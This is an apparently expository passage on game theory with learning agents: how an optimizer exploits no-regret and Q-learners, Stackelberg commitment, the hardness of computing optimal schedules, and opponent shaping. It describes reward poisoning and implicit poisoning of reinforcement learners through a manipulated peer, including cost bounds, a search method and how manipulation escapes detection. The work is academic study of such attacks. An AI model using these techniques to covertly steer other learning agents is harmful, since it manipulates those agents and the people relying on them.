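To exploit the learner's average mixture, the optimizer deviates from its max-min strategy by an amount that shrinks as 1/√*t*. These deviations sum to order √*T*, but the learner's response stays small because its learning rate is falling. The method works if the learner's average mixture converges and some strategy can earn more than the game's value against it. The optimizer must estimate that average well enough to identify such a strategy, but it doesn't need to know when the game will end.

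Noise can make this method work where it otherwise wouldn't. Without noise, a learner facing an even mixture in rock-paper-scissors plays each action a third of the time, which no strategy can beat. Suppose instead that its errors accumulate from round to round, and that the errors for rock are much larger than the others. If its learning rate falls more slowly than 1/√*t*, the learner ends up almost always playing the action with the highest recorded total. The error for rock is positive about half the time, so rock leads in about half of all runs, and paper and scissors in about a quarter each. Paper then earns an average of ½ − ¼ = ¼ against the learner, although the value of the game is 0.

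Whether noise interferes with alternation depends on whether the errors accumulate. If each round brings a new error of the same typical size, the errors affect the learner less as its learning rate falls, and the optimizer's surplus grows as fast as it would without noise. Errors that accumulate have a typical size of √*t*. If the learning rate is 1/√*t*, they continue to affect the learner's choices but don't overwhelm them. Alternation then still earns a surplus of order √*T*, provided the distribution of the errors changes little enough from one round to the next. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis confirm this for several kinds of noise, including normally distributed errors.

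Accumulating errors protect a learner whose rate falls more slowly than 1/√*t*. In matching pennies, one side of the coin usually has a clear lead in the learner's totals, so a single move by the optimizer rarely changes what the learner does next. If the rate falls as *t*^(−1/4) and there are no errors, an optimizer that alternates its moves earns a surplus of order *T*^(3/4), or about 31,600 over a million rounds, ignoring constants. With accumulating errors, no sequence fixed in advance can earn more than order √*T*, or about 1,000 over the same number of rounds. But the learner could have limited its loss to the same order without the errors by letting its rate fall as 1/√*t*.

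## Why can a player gain more from a learner in a general-sum game?

In a general-sum game, the optimizer's gains don't have to come from the learner, so a limit on the learner's regret doesn't limit the optimizer's payoff. Against common learning rules, an optimizer can sometimes earn a fixed amount above its Stackelberg value in every round, however long the game lasts, while the learner's regret stays close to zero.

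The commitment example from the first section shows where the zero-sum proof breaks down. The optimizer picks the row:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the optimizer mixes Up and Down evenly, Left and Right both earn the learner an average of 0.5, so it has no regret whichever it plays. But the optimizer averages 0.5 against Left and 2.5 against Right. The learner can therefore change the optimizer's average payoff by 2 per round without changing its own.

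### Securing the Stackelberg value

The Stackelberg value of this game is 2.5, but only if the learner breaks the tie in the optimizer's favor. Deng and colleagues prove that the optimizer can get as close to this value as it likes against any no-regret learner, by giving up a little of its payoff to remove the tie. Suppose the optimizer plays Up 49% of the time. Left then earns the learner 0.49 and Right earns 0.51, so each round of Left adds 0.02 to the learner's regret. A learner whose regret is at most *R* can therefore play Left in at most 50*R* rounds. In the other rounds, the optimizer averages 2.49.

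If the optimizer moves away from the even mixture by playing Up with probability ½ − *d*, it gives up *d* in every round. It also loses another 2 in each round in which the learner plays Left, which happens in at most *R*/(2*d*) rounds. Its total shortfall over *T* rounds is therefore at most *dT* + *R*/*d*. This bound is smallest when *d* = √(*R*/*T*), where it equals 2√(*RT*). For exponential weights over a million rounds, *R* is about 1,665 by Hartline's bound, so the optimizer can expect at least 2.42 per round. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) proves that a shortfall of order √(*RT*) is essentially the best an optimizer can guarantee against every learner with that much regret.

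Deng and colleagues point out that the Stackelberg value is never lower than the optimizer's payoff in a Nash equilibrium and is often higher, as it is here.

The guarantee depends on the optimizer being able to play so that the learner's only best response is the action the optimizer wants. Deng and colleagues therefore exclude games in which the learner has a weakly dominated action, meaning one that some other action or mixture of actions always equals or beats. Suppose Left and Right always give the learner the same payoff, while the optimizer gets 1 when the learner plays Right and 0 when it plays Left. The Stackelberg value is 1, because the definition breaks ties in the optimizer's favor. But a learner that always plays Left has no regret, and the optimizer gets 0 whatever it does. Zhang and colleagues note that exact ties like this have probability zero if the payoffs are drawn at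 random, although payoffs that people set in round numbers could easily produce them.

### A game in which the optimizer can do better

Deng and colleagues then show that the Stackelberg value isn't always the most an optimizer can get. In their example the learner has three actions:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

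The optimizer earns a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. If it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid and the optimizer gets −2. If it commits to Bottom with probability *p* ≤ ½, it gets 0 against Left, −2 against Mid and 4*p* − 2 against Right, so it never gets more than 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Now suppose the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500 rounds, against a learner that always plays the action with the highest total so far. The learner starts with Left and breaks a later tie in favor of Right. These are the totals that each action would have earned:

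| After round | Left | Mid | Right | Learner's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 | Right |
| 750 | −245 | −250 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 | (game over) |

The learner plays Left for the first 505 rounds, which gives the optimizer 0. It then plays Right for 495 rounds while the optimizer plays Bottom, which gives the optimizer 2 × 495 = 990, or an average of 0.99 per round over all 1,000 rounds.

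The learner earns 5 in the first 500 rounds, loses 5 in the next five rounds and earns 0 after that, so its total is 0. Always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have earned −495, so the learner's regret is zero. In a zero-sum game, an optimizer facing a learner with zero regret could not have earned more than the value of the game.

A learner that always plays the leading action is an extreme case, and it isn't a no-regret learner in general. But the same schedule works against exponential weights. Over a million rounds with a learning rate of 0.001, the optimizer earns about 850,000, or 0.85 per round, while the learner's regret is only about 400. Most of the optimizer's shortfall comes from the first half, because Left's advantage is so small that the learner takes a long time to play it consistently.

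Deng and colleagues prove that the schedule works against every mean-based learner, and the optimizer doesn't need to know which one it faces. They set the small payoff in the top-left cell to √γ, where γ measures how closely the learner follows the leading action. This is large enough for the learner to favor Left in the first half, but small enough for Left's lead to disappear quickly in the second. With γ = 0.0001, which gives the 0.01 in the table, their calculation guarantees the optimizer about 0.96 per round. The guarantee approaches 1 as γ shrinks.

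### Why the learner responds too late

Mean-based learners respond to the average of the optimizer's past moves. In round 900 of the example, the optimizer has played Top 500 times and Bottom 399 times, and Right is the best response to that record. Mid would be the best response to Bottom, the optimizer's current move, but it doesn't become the best response to the record until the optimizer has played Bottom as often as Top. The longer the first half, the longer the learner lags in the second, so the optimizer's gain grows in proportion to the length of the game.

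In matching pennies, the row player gains nothing from a lag of the same length. Suppose row shows tails for the first half of the game and heads for the second. The column player learns to show heads and wins about 1 per round in the first half. It keeps showing heads in the second half, so row wins about 1 per round and the two halves cancel out. To mislead the learner about its next moves, row has to let it win first. In the game above, the optimizer loses nothing while the learner is learning to play Left, because Left gives the optimizer 0. The optimizer then gets 2 per round.

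This profit depends on the game ending at the right time. If the players unexpectedly continued for another 1,000 rounds, the optimizer could at best break even over those rounds. Another round of Bottom would make Mid the leading action, and the optimizer would then lose 2 per round. To make Left lead again, it would have to play Top about 49,500 times, again losing 2 per round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis list the best long-run average as an open problem because a large profit over a fixed number of rounds may disappear from the average if the game goes on forever.

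The learner could have earned 495 more by playing Mid every time it played Right, so its swap regret is large even though its regret is zero. The optimizer can earn no more than roughly its Stackelberg value against a no-swap-regret learner, or against any no-regret learner with only two actions. So no schedule can earn the optimizer much more than 2.5 per round in the game with Up and Down.

The first result of this kind came from auctions. Assos and colleagues credit it to Braverman and colleagues, who showed in 2018 that a seller facing a mean-based buyer can capture almost all the gain from trade. This can be much more than the seller would get from a buyer who thinks ahead. Later researchers found similar profits in contracts, where one party pays another for results, and in persuasion, where one party decides what information to reveal.

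### Steering the learner's totals

To find the best schedule in an arbitrary game, Deng and colleagues treat the learner as a moving point whose coordinates are the totals that each of the learner's actions would have earned so far. Each move by the optimizer pushes the point in a direction that depends on the learner's payoffs, and the learner's next action depends on which coordinate is largest. The optimizer has to choose a path that keeps the point for as long as possible in the regions where the optimizer earns most.

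Only the differences between totals matter, so two coordinates are enough for three actions. In the example, let *x* be the total for Left minus the total for Right, and *y* the total for Mid minus the total for Right. Each Top changes (*x*, *y*) by (0.01, −1) and each Bottom by (−1, 1). The learner plays Right when both coordinates are negative. The optimizer's path starts at (0, 0) and goes to (5, −500), where Left leads. It then enters Right's region at (0, −495) and crosses it, reaching the border with Mid at (−495, 0) as the game ends.

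The optimizer can replace its moves within one region with their average without changing its payoff, so it only needs to decide where to cross from one region to the next. The length of the game doesn't affect which path is best, because a path scaled to twice the length passes through the same regions and earns twice as much. Deng and colleagues prove that the best path gives the highest average payoff that a schedule fixed in advance can guarantee against every mean-based learner, up to an arbitrarily small error. They don't give a way to find this path, but they conjecture that a best path needs no more steps than the learner has actions, or else repeats a pattern of at most that many steps, possibly on a growing scale.

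### How hard it is to find the best path

In 2024, Assos and colleagues gave the first evidence that no efficient method exists for computing the optimizer's best strategy against a learner. Their learner uses fictitious play, which always chooses the action that would have earned the most in total over past rounds. They built games in which the optimizer can earn the maximum in every round only by solving the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a route through a network can visit every point once and return to the start. No efficient method for this problem exists unless P = NP.

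Assos and colleagues acknowledged two limitations. Their proof concerns the difference between totals of *T* and *T* − 1, so an efficient method might still come close enough for practical purposes, and fictitious play isn't a no-regret algorithm. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) removed both limitations in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*. They proved that, unless P = NP, any efficient method sometimes falls short of the best schedule against exponential weights by a fixed amount per round. This holds even if the learner changes its behavior very slowly and has few actions compared with the number of rounds.

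Both proofs assumed the optimizer plays a single action in each round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that allowing mixtures doesn't make the problem easier, although it does for the Stackelberg value. They also extend the result from exponential weights to other mean-based learners, provided γ shrinks fast enough as the game gets longer. In the games they construct, the learner has one rewarding action for each point in a network. The optimizer can "activate" a point, which raises the total for that point's action. It can then "harvest" the point, which earns the optimizer 1 whenever the learner plays the action but also lowers the action's total.

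The learner also has an "alarm" action for every link in the network. The alarm's total rises when the optimizer activates either end of the link, and harvesting doesn't lower it. If the optimizer activates both ends, the alarm overtakes the rewarding actions and the optimizer earns nothing. The most the optimizer can earn therefore depends on how many points it can activate without including two that share a link. Finding that number is another problem with no known efficient solution, even approximately.

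These results concern the worst case and don't protect learners in ordinary games. In the last proof, the unavoidable loss is at most 1/48 per round on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, and it arises in games designed to be difficult. Deng and colleagues found their profitable schedule by hand, and researchers have found efficient methods for particular auctions and contracts. The Stackelberg commitment is also easy to compute when both players' payoffs are known. For each of the learner's actions, the optimizer uses a linear program to find the best mixture that makes that action a best response, then picks the best of these mixtures. An optimizer with limited computing power can therefore still secure nearly the Stackelberg value, even if it can't tell how much more it could earn.

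### Exploiting a Q-learner

*Strategizing against Q-learners* (Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin, 2024) numerically solves a similar steering problem for a different kind of learner. A Q-learner estimates what each action is worth and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. After each round, it moves its estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the payoff it received. In the paper's experiments, it moves the estimate by 5% of the difference between the two. Older payoffs therefore count for less and less, unlike in a mean-based learner's totals.

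The optimizer knows the learning rule and sees every action, so it can calculate the learner's estimates exactly. Arslantas and colleagues divided the possible values of each estimate into 100 intervals and computed the optimizer's best move for every combination of intervals. Their optimizer values each round at 80% of the one before, so it mostly plans a few rounds ahead.

When two Q-learners played the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated about 95% of the time. When a strategic player replaced one of them, cooperation fell to 60%, because the strategic player defected while getting the learner to cooperate. That player's average payoff rose from 0.104 to 0.205. The learner's update rule probably made this easier. A Q-learner updates its estimate only for the action it takes, so if its estimate for defection is too low, it can keep cooperating for a long time without correcting that estimate.

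In a random zero-sum game with four actions per player, the strategic player's payoff rose by less, from 0.447 to 0.534. The payoffs of the two games are on different scales, so these results don't show that general-sum games are easier to exploit. The zero-sum result doesn't contradict the limit in the previous section, because that limit applies to no-regret learners and this Q-learner never stops reacting to recent payoffs at the same rate. Arslantas and colleagues compared the strategic player with another Q-learner rather than with the value of the game, so their figures don't measure a surplus.

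### When the optimizer doesn't know the learner's payoffs

The results so far assume that the optimizer knows the learner's payoffs. Zhang and colleagues show that an optimizer that knows only its own payoffs is no longer guaranteed its Stackelberg value. They construct two games in which the optimizer's payoffs are the same but the learner's differ. Whatever method the optimizer uses, some no-regret learner can keep it a fixed amount per round below its Stackelberg value in one of them. If the optimizer knew which game it was playing, it could get nearly the full value in either. It can't find out reliably because the learner can hide its payoffs without having much regret.

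The optimizer can succeed if it knows enough about how the learner learns. In the game with Up and Down, it needs to find the mixture at which the learner's best response changes from Left to Right. Suppose the learner always shifts its own mixture towards whatever would have been better in the last round. The optimizer can play an even mixture of Up and Down and see which way the learner moves. That rules out half the range, and the optimizer next tries the middle of what remains. Ten such tests narrow the range to about 0.1 percentage points. The optimizer then commits to a mixture slightly on the profitable side of the boundary. For learners with more actions, Zhang and colleagues give a method for an optimizer that knows the learner's exact update rule and step size. The optimizer plays each of its own actions in turn and works out the learner's payoffs from how the learner's mixture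 changes, averaging over many rounds to remove noise.

Testing different mixtures against a mean-based learner can be slow. According to Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Brown and colleagues proved in 2023 that in some games an optimizer needs exponentially many rounds to learn its Stackelberg strategy against a mean-based learner, but far fewer against a no-swap-regret learner. A mean-based learner responds to the average of the optimizer's past moves, so the optimizer has to play a new mixture long enough to change that average before it can see the learner's response. This lag slows down an uninformed optimizer, although an informed one can profit from it.

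*Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) pursues an easier goal, a commitment that the optimizer can't improve with small changes. The optimizer can find one without moving the learner's average very far. Such a commitment may be much worse than the best one overall, but in security games, where a defender chooses how to guard several targets, the two are equally good. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) instead studies how an optimizer could use machine-learned predictions to find an approximate Stackelberg strategy. With either approach, the optimizer may still earn less than it could by changing its strategy over time, as in the three-action game.

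### When there are several learners

With one learner, the optimizer can secure nearly its Stackelberg value because a small change to its mixture is enough to break a tie. With two learners, it may also matter how they coordinate with each other. D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, gives an example in which the optimizer has only one action, so it can't influence the learners at all. One learner chooses the row and the other the column. Both get 1 in the top-left and bottom-right cells and 0 in the others. The tables show only the optimizer's payoffs:

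| First game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 1 |

| Second game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 0 |

In the first game, the optimizer's Stackelberg value is 1 if the learners choose the equilibrium it prefers, Bottom and Right. But if they start with Top and Left, they can stay there forever without regret, and the optimizer gets 0.

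A more cautious definition of the Stackelberg value assumes that the learners choose the equilibrium that is worst for the optimizer. In the second game, every equilibrium gives the optimizer 0, so the Stackelberg value is 0 under either definition. But D'Andrea constructs two no-regret learners that cycle through Top–Left, Bottom–Right and Bottom–Left. Each learner earns 1 in two rounds out of three, and could not have earned more by playing any single action throughout. The optimizer gets 0, 0 and −1 over the three rounds, an average of −⅓. These learners follow tie-breaking rules designed to produce the cycle, so the example shows that the optimizer can get less than its Stackelberg value but doesn't show that this is likely.

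D'Andrea also proves that an optimizer can commit to a fixed mixture and earn, in the long run, at least nearly what it would get if the learners settled on the coarse correlated equilibrium that is worst for it. This holds whatever no-regret algorithms the learners use. In the second game this worst case is exactly −⅓, so no behavior by no-regret learners could be worse for the optimizer than the cycle.

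Arslantas and colleagues found that a strategic player facing two Q-learners could also earn more than a third Q-learner would in its place. When its interests matched the learners', everyone's average payoff rose from 0.159 to 0.240. When its interests were opposed to theirs, its own payoff rose from −0.147 to −0.081, and each learner's fell from 0.147 to 0.081. In another experiment, two strategic players with opposite interests competed over a single Q-learner whose payoffs differed from both of theirs. The Q-learner's average payoff was 0.485, compared with 0.428 when all three players were Q-learners.

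## What can a player not make a learner do?

A player can't get a learner to settle on an action that is never the learner's best reply. An attacker can report any rewards within the allowed range, but a player can only choose how often the learner faces each row of its real payoff table. Each action then earns the learner the average of its payoffs across the rows, weighted by how often each row is played. If some mixture of other actions does better than an action in every row, it also does better on average whatever the weights, so that action can't be the best reply.

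### Averages of real payoffs

In the prisoner's dilemma, the learner's own payoffs are:

| Optimizer's move | Learner cooperates | Learner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 5 |
| **Defect** | 0 | 1 |
| **Even mixture** | 1.5 | 3 |

If the optimizer cooperates with probability *p*, the learner earns 1 + *p* more on average by defecting than by cooperating. This difference is always between 1 and 2, so no choice of *p* makes cooperation better for the learner. An attacker can make cooperation appear better by reporting false payoffs, as in the poisoned prisoner's dilemma above.

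Each time the learner cooperates, it earns at least 1 less than defecting would have earned in that round, so its regret is at least the number of rounds in which it cooperates. By Hartline's bound, exponential weights has an expected regret of at most about 830 over 10,000 rounds and 8,300 over a million. On average, it therefore cooperates in at most about 8.3% of rounds in the shorter game and 0.83% in the longer one, whatever the optimizer does.

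The optimizer could try to change this by cooperating only after the learner has cooperated. But regret is calculated with the optimizer's moves held fixed, so a learner that chooses between single moves ignores how cooperating affects what the optimizer does later. Learners that remember earlier rounds can learn to cooperate. The Q-learners in the previous section often cooperated too, but they aren't guaranteed to have low regret.

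### A game where inaction has to be good enough

*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a player can sometimes induce the action it wants. Another player, the learner's peer, chooses A or B. The learner can also choose A or B, or do nothing. It earns 1 for matching the peer, 0 for a mismatch and *r* for doing nothing, where *r* is between 0 and 1.

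| Peer's move | Learner plays A | Learner plays B | Learner does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | *r* |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | *r* |

Suppose somebody controls the peer and wants the learner to do nothing. If the peer always plays A or always plays B, the learner earns 1 by matching it, which is more than *r*, so the peer has to play at random. If it plays A with probability *p*, the learner earns *p* on average with A and 1 − *p* with B, and the larger of these is never below 0.5. Doing nothing can therefore be better by ε only if *r* is at least 0.5 + ε. With *r* = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, any *p* between 0.4 and 0.6 works.

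With *r* = 0.4, no *p* works. Neither A nor B alone dominates doing nothing, because each earns 0 against one of the peer's moves. But a learner that mixes A and B evenly earns 0.5 on average whatever the peer does, so this mixture dominates doing nothing.

An attacker doesn't need the peer's help. If the peer always plays A, the attacker can report a reward of 1 + ε for doing nothing. If a reward above 1 would look suspicious, the attacker can instead lower the reported reward for matching, for example from 1 to 0.3 when *r* = 0.4 and ε = 0.1.

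Deng and colleagues prove the general condition using Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. An optimizer can make an action the learner's only best response, by some margin, unless another action or mixture always does at least as well. The minimax theorem also shows this when applied to a zero-sum game in which one player chooses the row, the other chooses an alternative to the target action, and the first player wins the target's payoff minus the alternative's. The value of this game is the largest margin by which the optimizer can make the target the best response. In the matching game, it is *r* − 0.5, which is 0.2 when *r* = 0.7 and −0.1 when *r* = 0.4.

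The test uses only the learner's payoffs, so changing the optimizer's payoffs doesn't change which actions the optimizer can induce, even when it turns a general-sum game into a zero-sum one or the reverse.

### Poisoning through a peer

Mohammadi and colleagues use the matching game to introduce implicit poisoning, in which a manipulator changes the peer's policy while the learner is training but can't change the learner's rewards. They consider this more practical than reward poisoning in many settings, because agents often compute their rewards internally, so outsiders can't change them.

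The peer has a default policy, which it would follow if nobody interfered. The manipulator looks for the policy closest to the default that makes the learner adopt the target behaviour:

minimise Cost(π₁, π₁⁰), subject to Opt^ε(π₁) ⊆ Π†(π₁)

π₁⁰ is the default policy and π₁ is its replacement. Opt^ε(π₁) contains every deterministic policy that brings the learner within ε of its best possible return against π₁. Π†(π₁) contains every policy that agrees with the target in all states reached by following the target. The manipulator therefore has to make the target better by enough that even a learner that accepts a slightly inferior policy adopts it.

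The cost represents the risk of detection. It is the sum of the absolute changes in the peer's action probabilities in each state, combined across states. In the matching game with *r* = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, a peer that would normally play only A has to play A 60% of the time and B 40%. The cost is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, out of a possible 2.

As in Stackelberg commitment, the learner responds to a fixed policy. But a Stackelberg leader maximises its own payoff, whatever response that produces, while this manipulator has no payoffs of its own and requires a particular response.

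### Why several states make the problem hard

In a game with one state, each action's average payoff is a linear function of the peer's probabilities, so a computer can easily find the optimal suitable policy. With several states, the learner's return depends on how often it reaches each state and what it earns there. The peer's policy can affect both, so the conditions that a suitable policy must meet contain products of the peer's probabilities and are no longer linear.

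Mohammadi and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any peer policy can induce the target is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in every game unless P = NP. They start from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which each variable must be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "*x* or *y* or not-*z*", has at least one true term. They turn the puzzle into a game that begins at a random clause, where the peer picks one of the three terms.

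If the peer picks *x*, the learner can take a fixed reward worth 1 or move to a state where the peer's action determines the learner's reward. The target behaviour is to move, so the peer has to make the reward in that state greater than 1. If the peer picks not-*x*, the learner can take 0 or move to the same state. The target behaviour is now to take 0, so the peer has to make the reward in that state negative.

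The peer could satisfy either requirement alone but not both, because it follows the same policy every time the learner reaches that state. So if it picks *x* in one clause, it can't pick not-*x* in another. A peer policy that induces the target gives a consistent solution to the puzzle, and every solution gives such a policy.

An attacker can avoid this conflict by reporting different rewards for each action and state. With no limits on false rewards, the attacker can always make the target optimal. Bounds on the rewards can rule out some targets, as the earlier sequential examples showed.

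The peer's problem becomes easy again if the peer's moves affect only rewards, not which state comes next, and if the target policy reaches every state. The peer then has no effect on how often the learner visits each state, and the conditions are linear.

### How much the peer has to change

A small change in the peer's behaviour can have only a limited effect. If the peer changes its probabilities in a state by a total of *d*, the learner's average immediate reward for any action there changes by at most *d* times the largest reward. Mohammadi and colleagues use this to prove a lower bound:

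cost ≥ ((1 − γ)/2) × χ/(*R* + γ*V*)

χ measures how much the learner would gain by departing from the target in one state if the peer kept its default policy, adjusted for how often the learner reaches that state. *R* is the size of the largest reward, *V* is the largest total the learner can expect from any state under the default and target policies, and γ is how much the learner values the next round relative to the current one.

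The easy case also has a proven upper bound, which can be understood as the cost of blending two policies. In the matching game with *r* = 0.7, doing nothing is worse than playing A by 0.3 if the peer plays its default policy, but better by 0.2 if the peer plays an even mixture. If the peer blends the two policies and gives 80% weight to the even mixture, doing nothing is better by the required 0.1. The bound assumes the largest possible distance between the two policies, which is 2, so it comes to 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The actual distance is 1, so the blend has a cost of 0.8.

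If the matching game is played once, γ is 0 and the lower bound is ½ × 0.3/1 = 0.15. The upper bound is more than ten times as large, so even in a very small game the two bounds give little information about the exact minimum cost, which is 0.8 here.

### Finding an attack in practice

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a search may still find good policies in ordinary games. Mohammadi and colleagues designed a search that temporarily treats the frequency of visits to each state as fixed. This makes the problem easy enough to solve, but the solution is reliable only if the peer's policy changes very little. The search therefore changes each probability by at most 0.01, recalculates the frequencies and repeats.

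They tested it on two tasks:

| Task | Peer's default | Target for the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation: nine states, with 5 for choosing the peer's direction and −5 otherwise | Always go left | Always go right |
| Inventory: the learner buys stock and the peer sets demand from 0 to 9 items | Choose demand at random | Buy enough to bring stock up to 7 |

The search found policies closer to the default than simple solutions, such as a peer that always goes right or always demands seven items. On a laptop, 200 steps took about 8 seconds for navigation and a minute and a half for inventory. Versions of the search that ignored distance from the default found policies farther from it, and versions that changed the policy in large steps were less reliable.

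The attack became harder when the learner accepted a less exact solution, and when the peer followed the manipulator's policy only part of the time. Partial control can be insufficient in the matching game, where the peer always plays A by default. If the manipulator controls the peer 30% of the time, the peer still plays A in at least 70% of rounds. The manipulator needs to bring this down to 60%, so it must control the peer at least 40% of the time.

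In some settings, the search found no successful policy. Because the search can miss solutions, this doesn't prove that the target was unreachable.

Mohammadi and colleagues also trained neural-network peers. In one task, both agents moved along a line five units long. The learner earned more the closer it was to a goal, but the target behavior was to stop between a quarter and three-quarters of a unit short of it. The peer could block the learner's way. In a two-dimensional version, the learner could walk around the peer, so the researchers added a penalty of 20 for getting too close to it.

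For each setting, five peers were trained, and then five new learners were trained against each peer. When the training gave enough weight to the target, the peers did better than simple strategies such as moving at random. In two dimensions, the target was for learners to stay about three units from the goal, and their average distance matched it almost exactly. But the same training method had no clear advantage in the navigation task.

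Increasing the penalty made the attack more successful and reduced its cost. The peer could influence the learner more because the learner's payoff depended more on where the peer stood.

### Everything an optimizer can bring about

In these experiments, each learner trained against a peer with a fixed policy. An optimizer that changes its moves over time can sometimes achieve more, for example by exploiting a mean-based learner's lag. A learning algorithm's menu, defined in the first section, includes the outcomes of both fixed and changing strategies.

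Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) introduced the idea in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*. They record the share of rounds that the players spend in each cell of the payoff table. These shares determine both players' average payoffs, regardless of the order of the rounds. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) uses this to let the learner choose between algorithms by comparing their menus, which are simpler than the algorithms themselves.

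An optimizer can repeat one mixture forever, so for each mixture, every menu must contain an outcome in which the optimizer plays that mixture and the learner gives some fixed response, possibly mixed. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that any set meeting this requirement is a menu if it is also closed and convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. Their proof uses Blackwell's approachability theorem, which shows when a player can steer average results towards a chosen set whatever its opponent does.

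For a no-swap-regret learner, the menu consists of the outcomes in which the optimizer repeats a mixed strategy and the learner plays a best response, along with averages of those outcomes. In games without weakly dominated actions, all no-swap-regret algorithms have this menu. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is also the menu of a learner that always defects. Every no-regret learner has this menu in that game because the learner has only two actions.

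In the matching game with *r* = 0.7, the optimizer can get a no-swap-regret learner to do nothing in almost every round, but only if the peer plays A in 30% to 70% of rounds. The optimizer therefore can't produce an outcome in which the peer always plays A and the learner does nothing.

The menu of any no-regret learner contains every outcome on the no-swap-regret menu and may contain others. In the three-action game from the previous section, the optimizer can spend about half the rounds in Top–Left and half in Bottom–Right against a mean-based learner. This can't happen against a no-swap-regret learner, because Mid is a better reply than Right in the rounds when the optimizer plays Bottom. The optimizer has made the mean-based learner play Right at the wrong time, but Right isn't a dominated action, since it is a best reply to an even mixture of Top and Bottom.

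### When low regret isn't enough

Mean-based learners almost never play dominated actions in a long game. In the matching game with *r* = 0.4, always doing nothing would have earned 0.4*t* after *t* rounds. The earnings from always playing A and always playing B would have added up to *t*, so at least one of these actions would have earned at least 0.5*t*. Doing nothing is therefore at least 0.1*t* worse than the better action, and the learner soon stops choosing it. A no-swap-regret learner also avoids it, since each round of doing nothing adds at least 0.1 to its swap regret on average.

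But a learner with three or more actions can have no regret and still play a dominated action often. Suppose the peer plays A and B equally often. The learner matches the peer's action in one round out of six and does nothing in the other five, so its average payoff is (1 + 5 × 0.4)/6 = 0.5. It would have earned the same by always playing A or always playing B, so its regret is zero, even though it played the dominated action, doing nothing, in five-sixths of the rounds.

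Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' results imply that an optimizer can bring this about against some no-regret algorithm. In their construction, the optimizer signals the outcome it wants with its first moves. Both players then follow a schedule that leads there, and the learner switches to a safer algorithm if the optimizer departs from the schedule. This learner is deliberately artificial, and exponential weights wouldn't behave this way because it is mean-based. But the example shows that low regret alone doesn't rule out every dominated action.

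With several learners, each row of one learner's table is a combination of the optimizer's move and the other learners' moves, so the optimizer directly controls only some of the weights. Collina and colleagues extend menus to this case and find that the simple test for one learner no longer works. Unless the learners share random numbers, they choose independently and may be unable to coordinate the response that a proposed menu requires.

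### Tampering costs and playing costs

Suppose *r* = 0.7 and the peer always plays A. To make doing nothing look 0.1 better than matching the peer, an attacker reports a reward of 0.6 instead of 1 whenever the learner matches. As in the earlier bandit example, the margin is 0.1 and each change is at most 0.4, so the total change is at most four times the learner's regret under the false rewards. For exponential weights over a million rounds, this bound is about 8,400, or less than 0.01 per round.

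An optimizer has to keep the peer's play mixed for as long as it wants the learner to do nothing. If it returned to always playing A, matching would become the better action again. How much this costs depends on the optimizer's own payoffs. Suppose first that the peer loses whatever the learner earns, and then that both earn the same amount:

| Peer's payoff per round when the learner best-responds | Peer always plays A | Peer mixes evenly |
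|---|---|---|
| **Zero-sum game** | −1 | −0.7 |
| **Shared payoffs** | 1 | 0.7 |

In the zero-sum game, the optimizer gains 0.3 per round by getting the learner to do nothing. With shared payoffs, it loses 0.3 per round by doing so, or 300,000 over a million rounds. The learner's payoffs and possible behaviour are the same in both games. These losses aren't directly comparable with the attack cost, which measures how much an attacker changes the rewards, not what the attacker would pay to change them.

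An attacker who alters rewards may also leave evidence, since anyone who knows that the reward for matching is 1 can see that a recorded 0.6 is false. An optimizer doesn't change any rewards, so checking the records won't reveal it. Mohammadi and colleagues treat unusual behaviour by the peer as the visible sign of manipulation, which an observer can notice only if they know how the peer normally behaves.

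The learner also makes a mistake in only one of the two cases. When the attacker gets it to do nothing, it could actually have earned 1 by matching the peer, so it loses 0.3 in each of those rounds. When the peer mixes evenly, matching would earn only 0.5, so the learner is right to do nothing. It earns less than it did when the peer always played A, but it can't recover the difference by changing its own action.

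## What happens when trained agents try to influence other agents' learning?

Trained agents can bring other learners to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some of these trained agents then exploit that cooperation, while others cooperate in return. In this technique, called opponent shaping, researchers train one agent, the shaper, to account for how its behaviour changes what other agents learn. Like the optimizers in earlier sections, a shaper acts only through its own moves. But it finds its strategy through training, whereas those optimizers mostly calculated theirs from the payoffs and the learning rule.

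The usual test opponent is a naive learner, which treats the other agent as a fixed part of its environment. After each episode (a series of rounds), it adjusts its policy slightly to earn more against the other agent's current policy.

### How memory makes cooperation worthwhile

In the previous section, no player could make a learner with low regret cooperate often, because defection earns more whatever the other player does in that round. The learners in this section choose among policies that react to earlier moves. In the simplest case, a policy for the prisoner's dilemma consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. One such policy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

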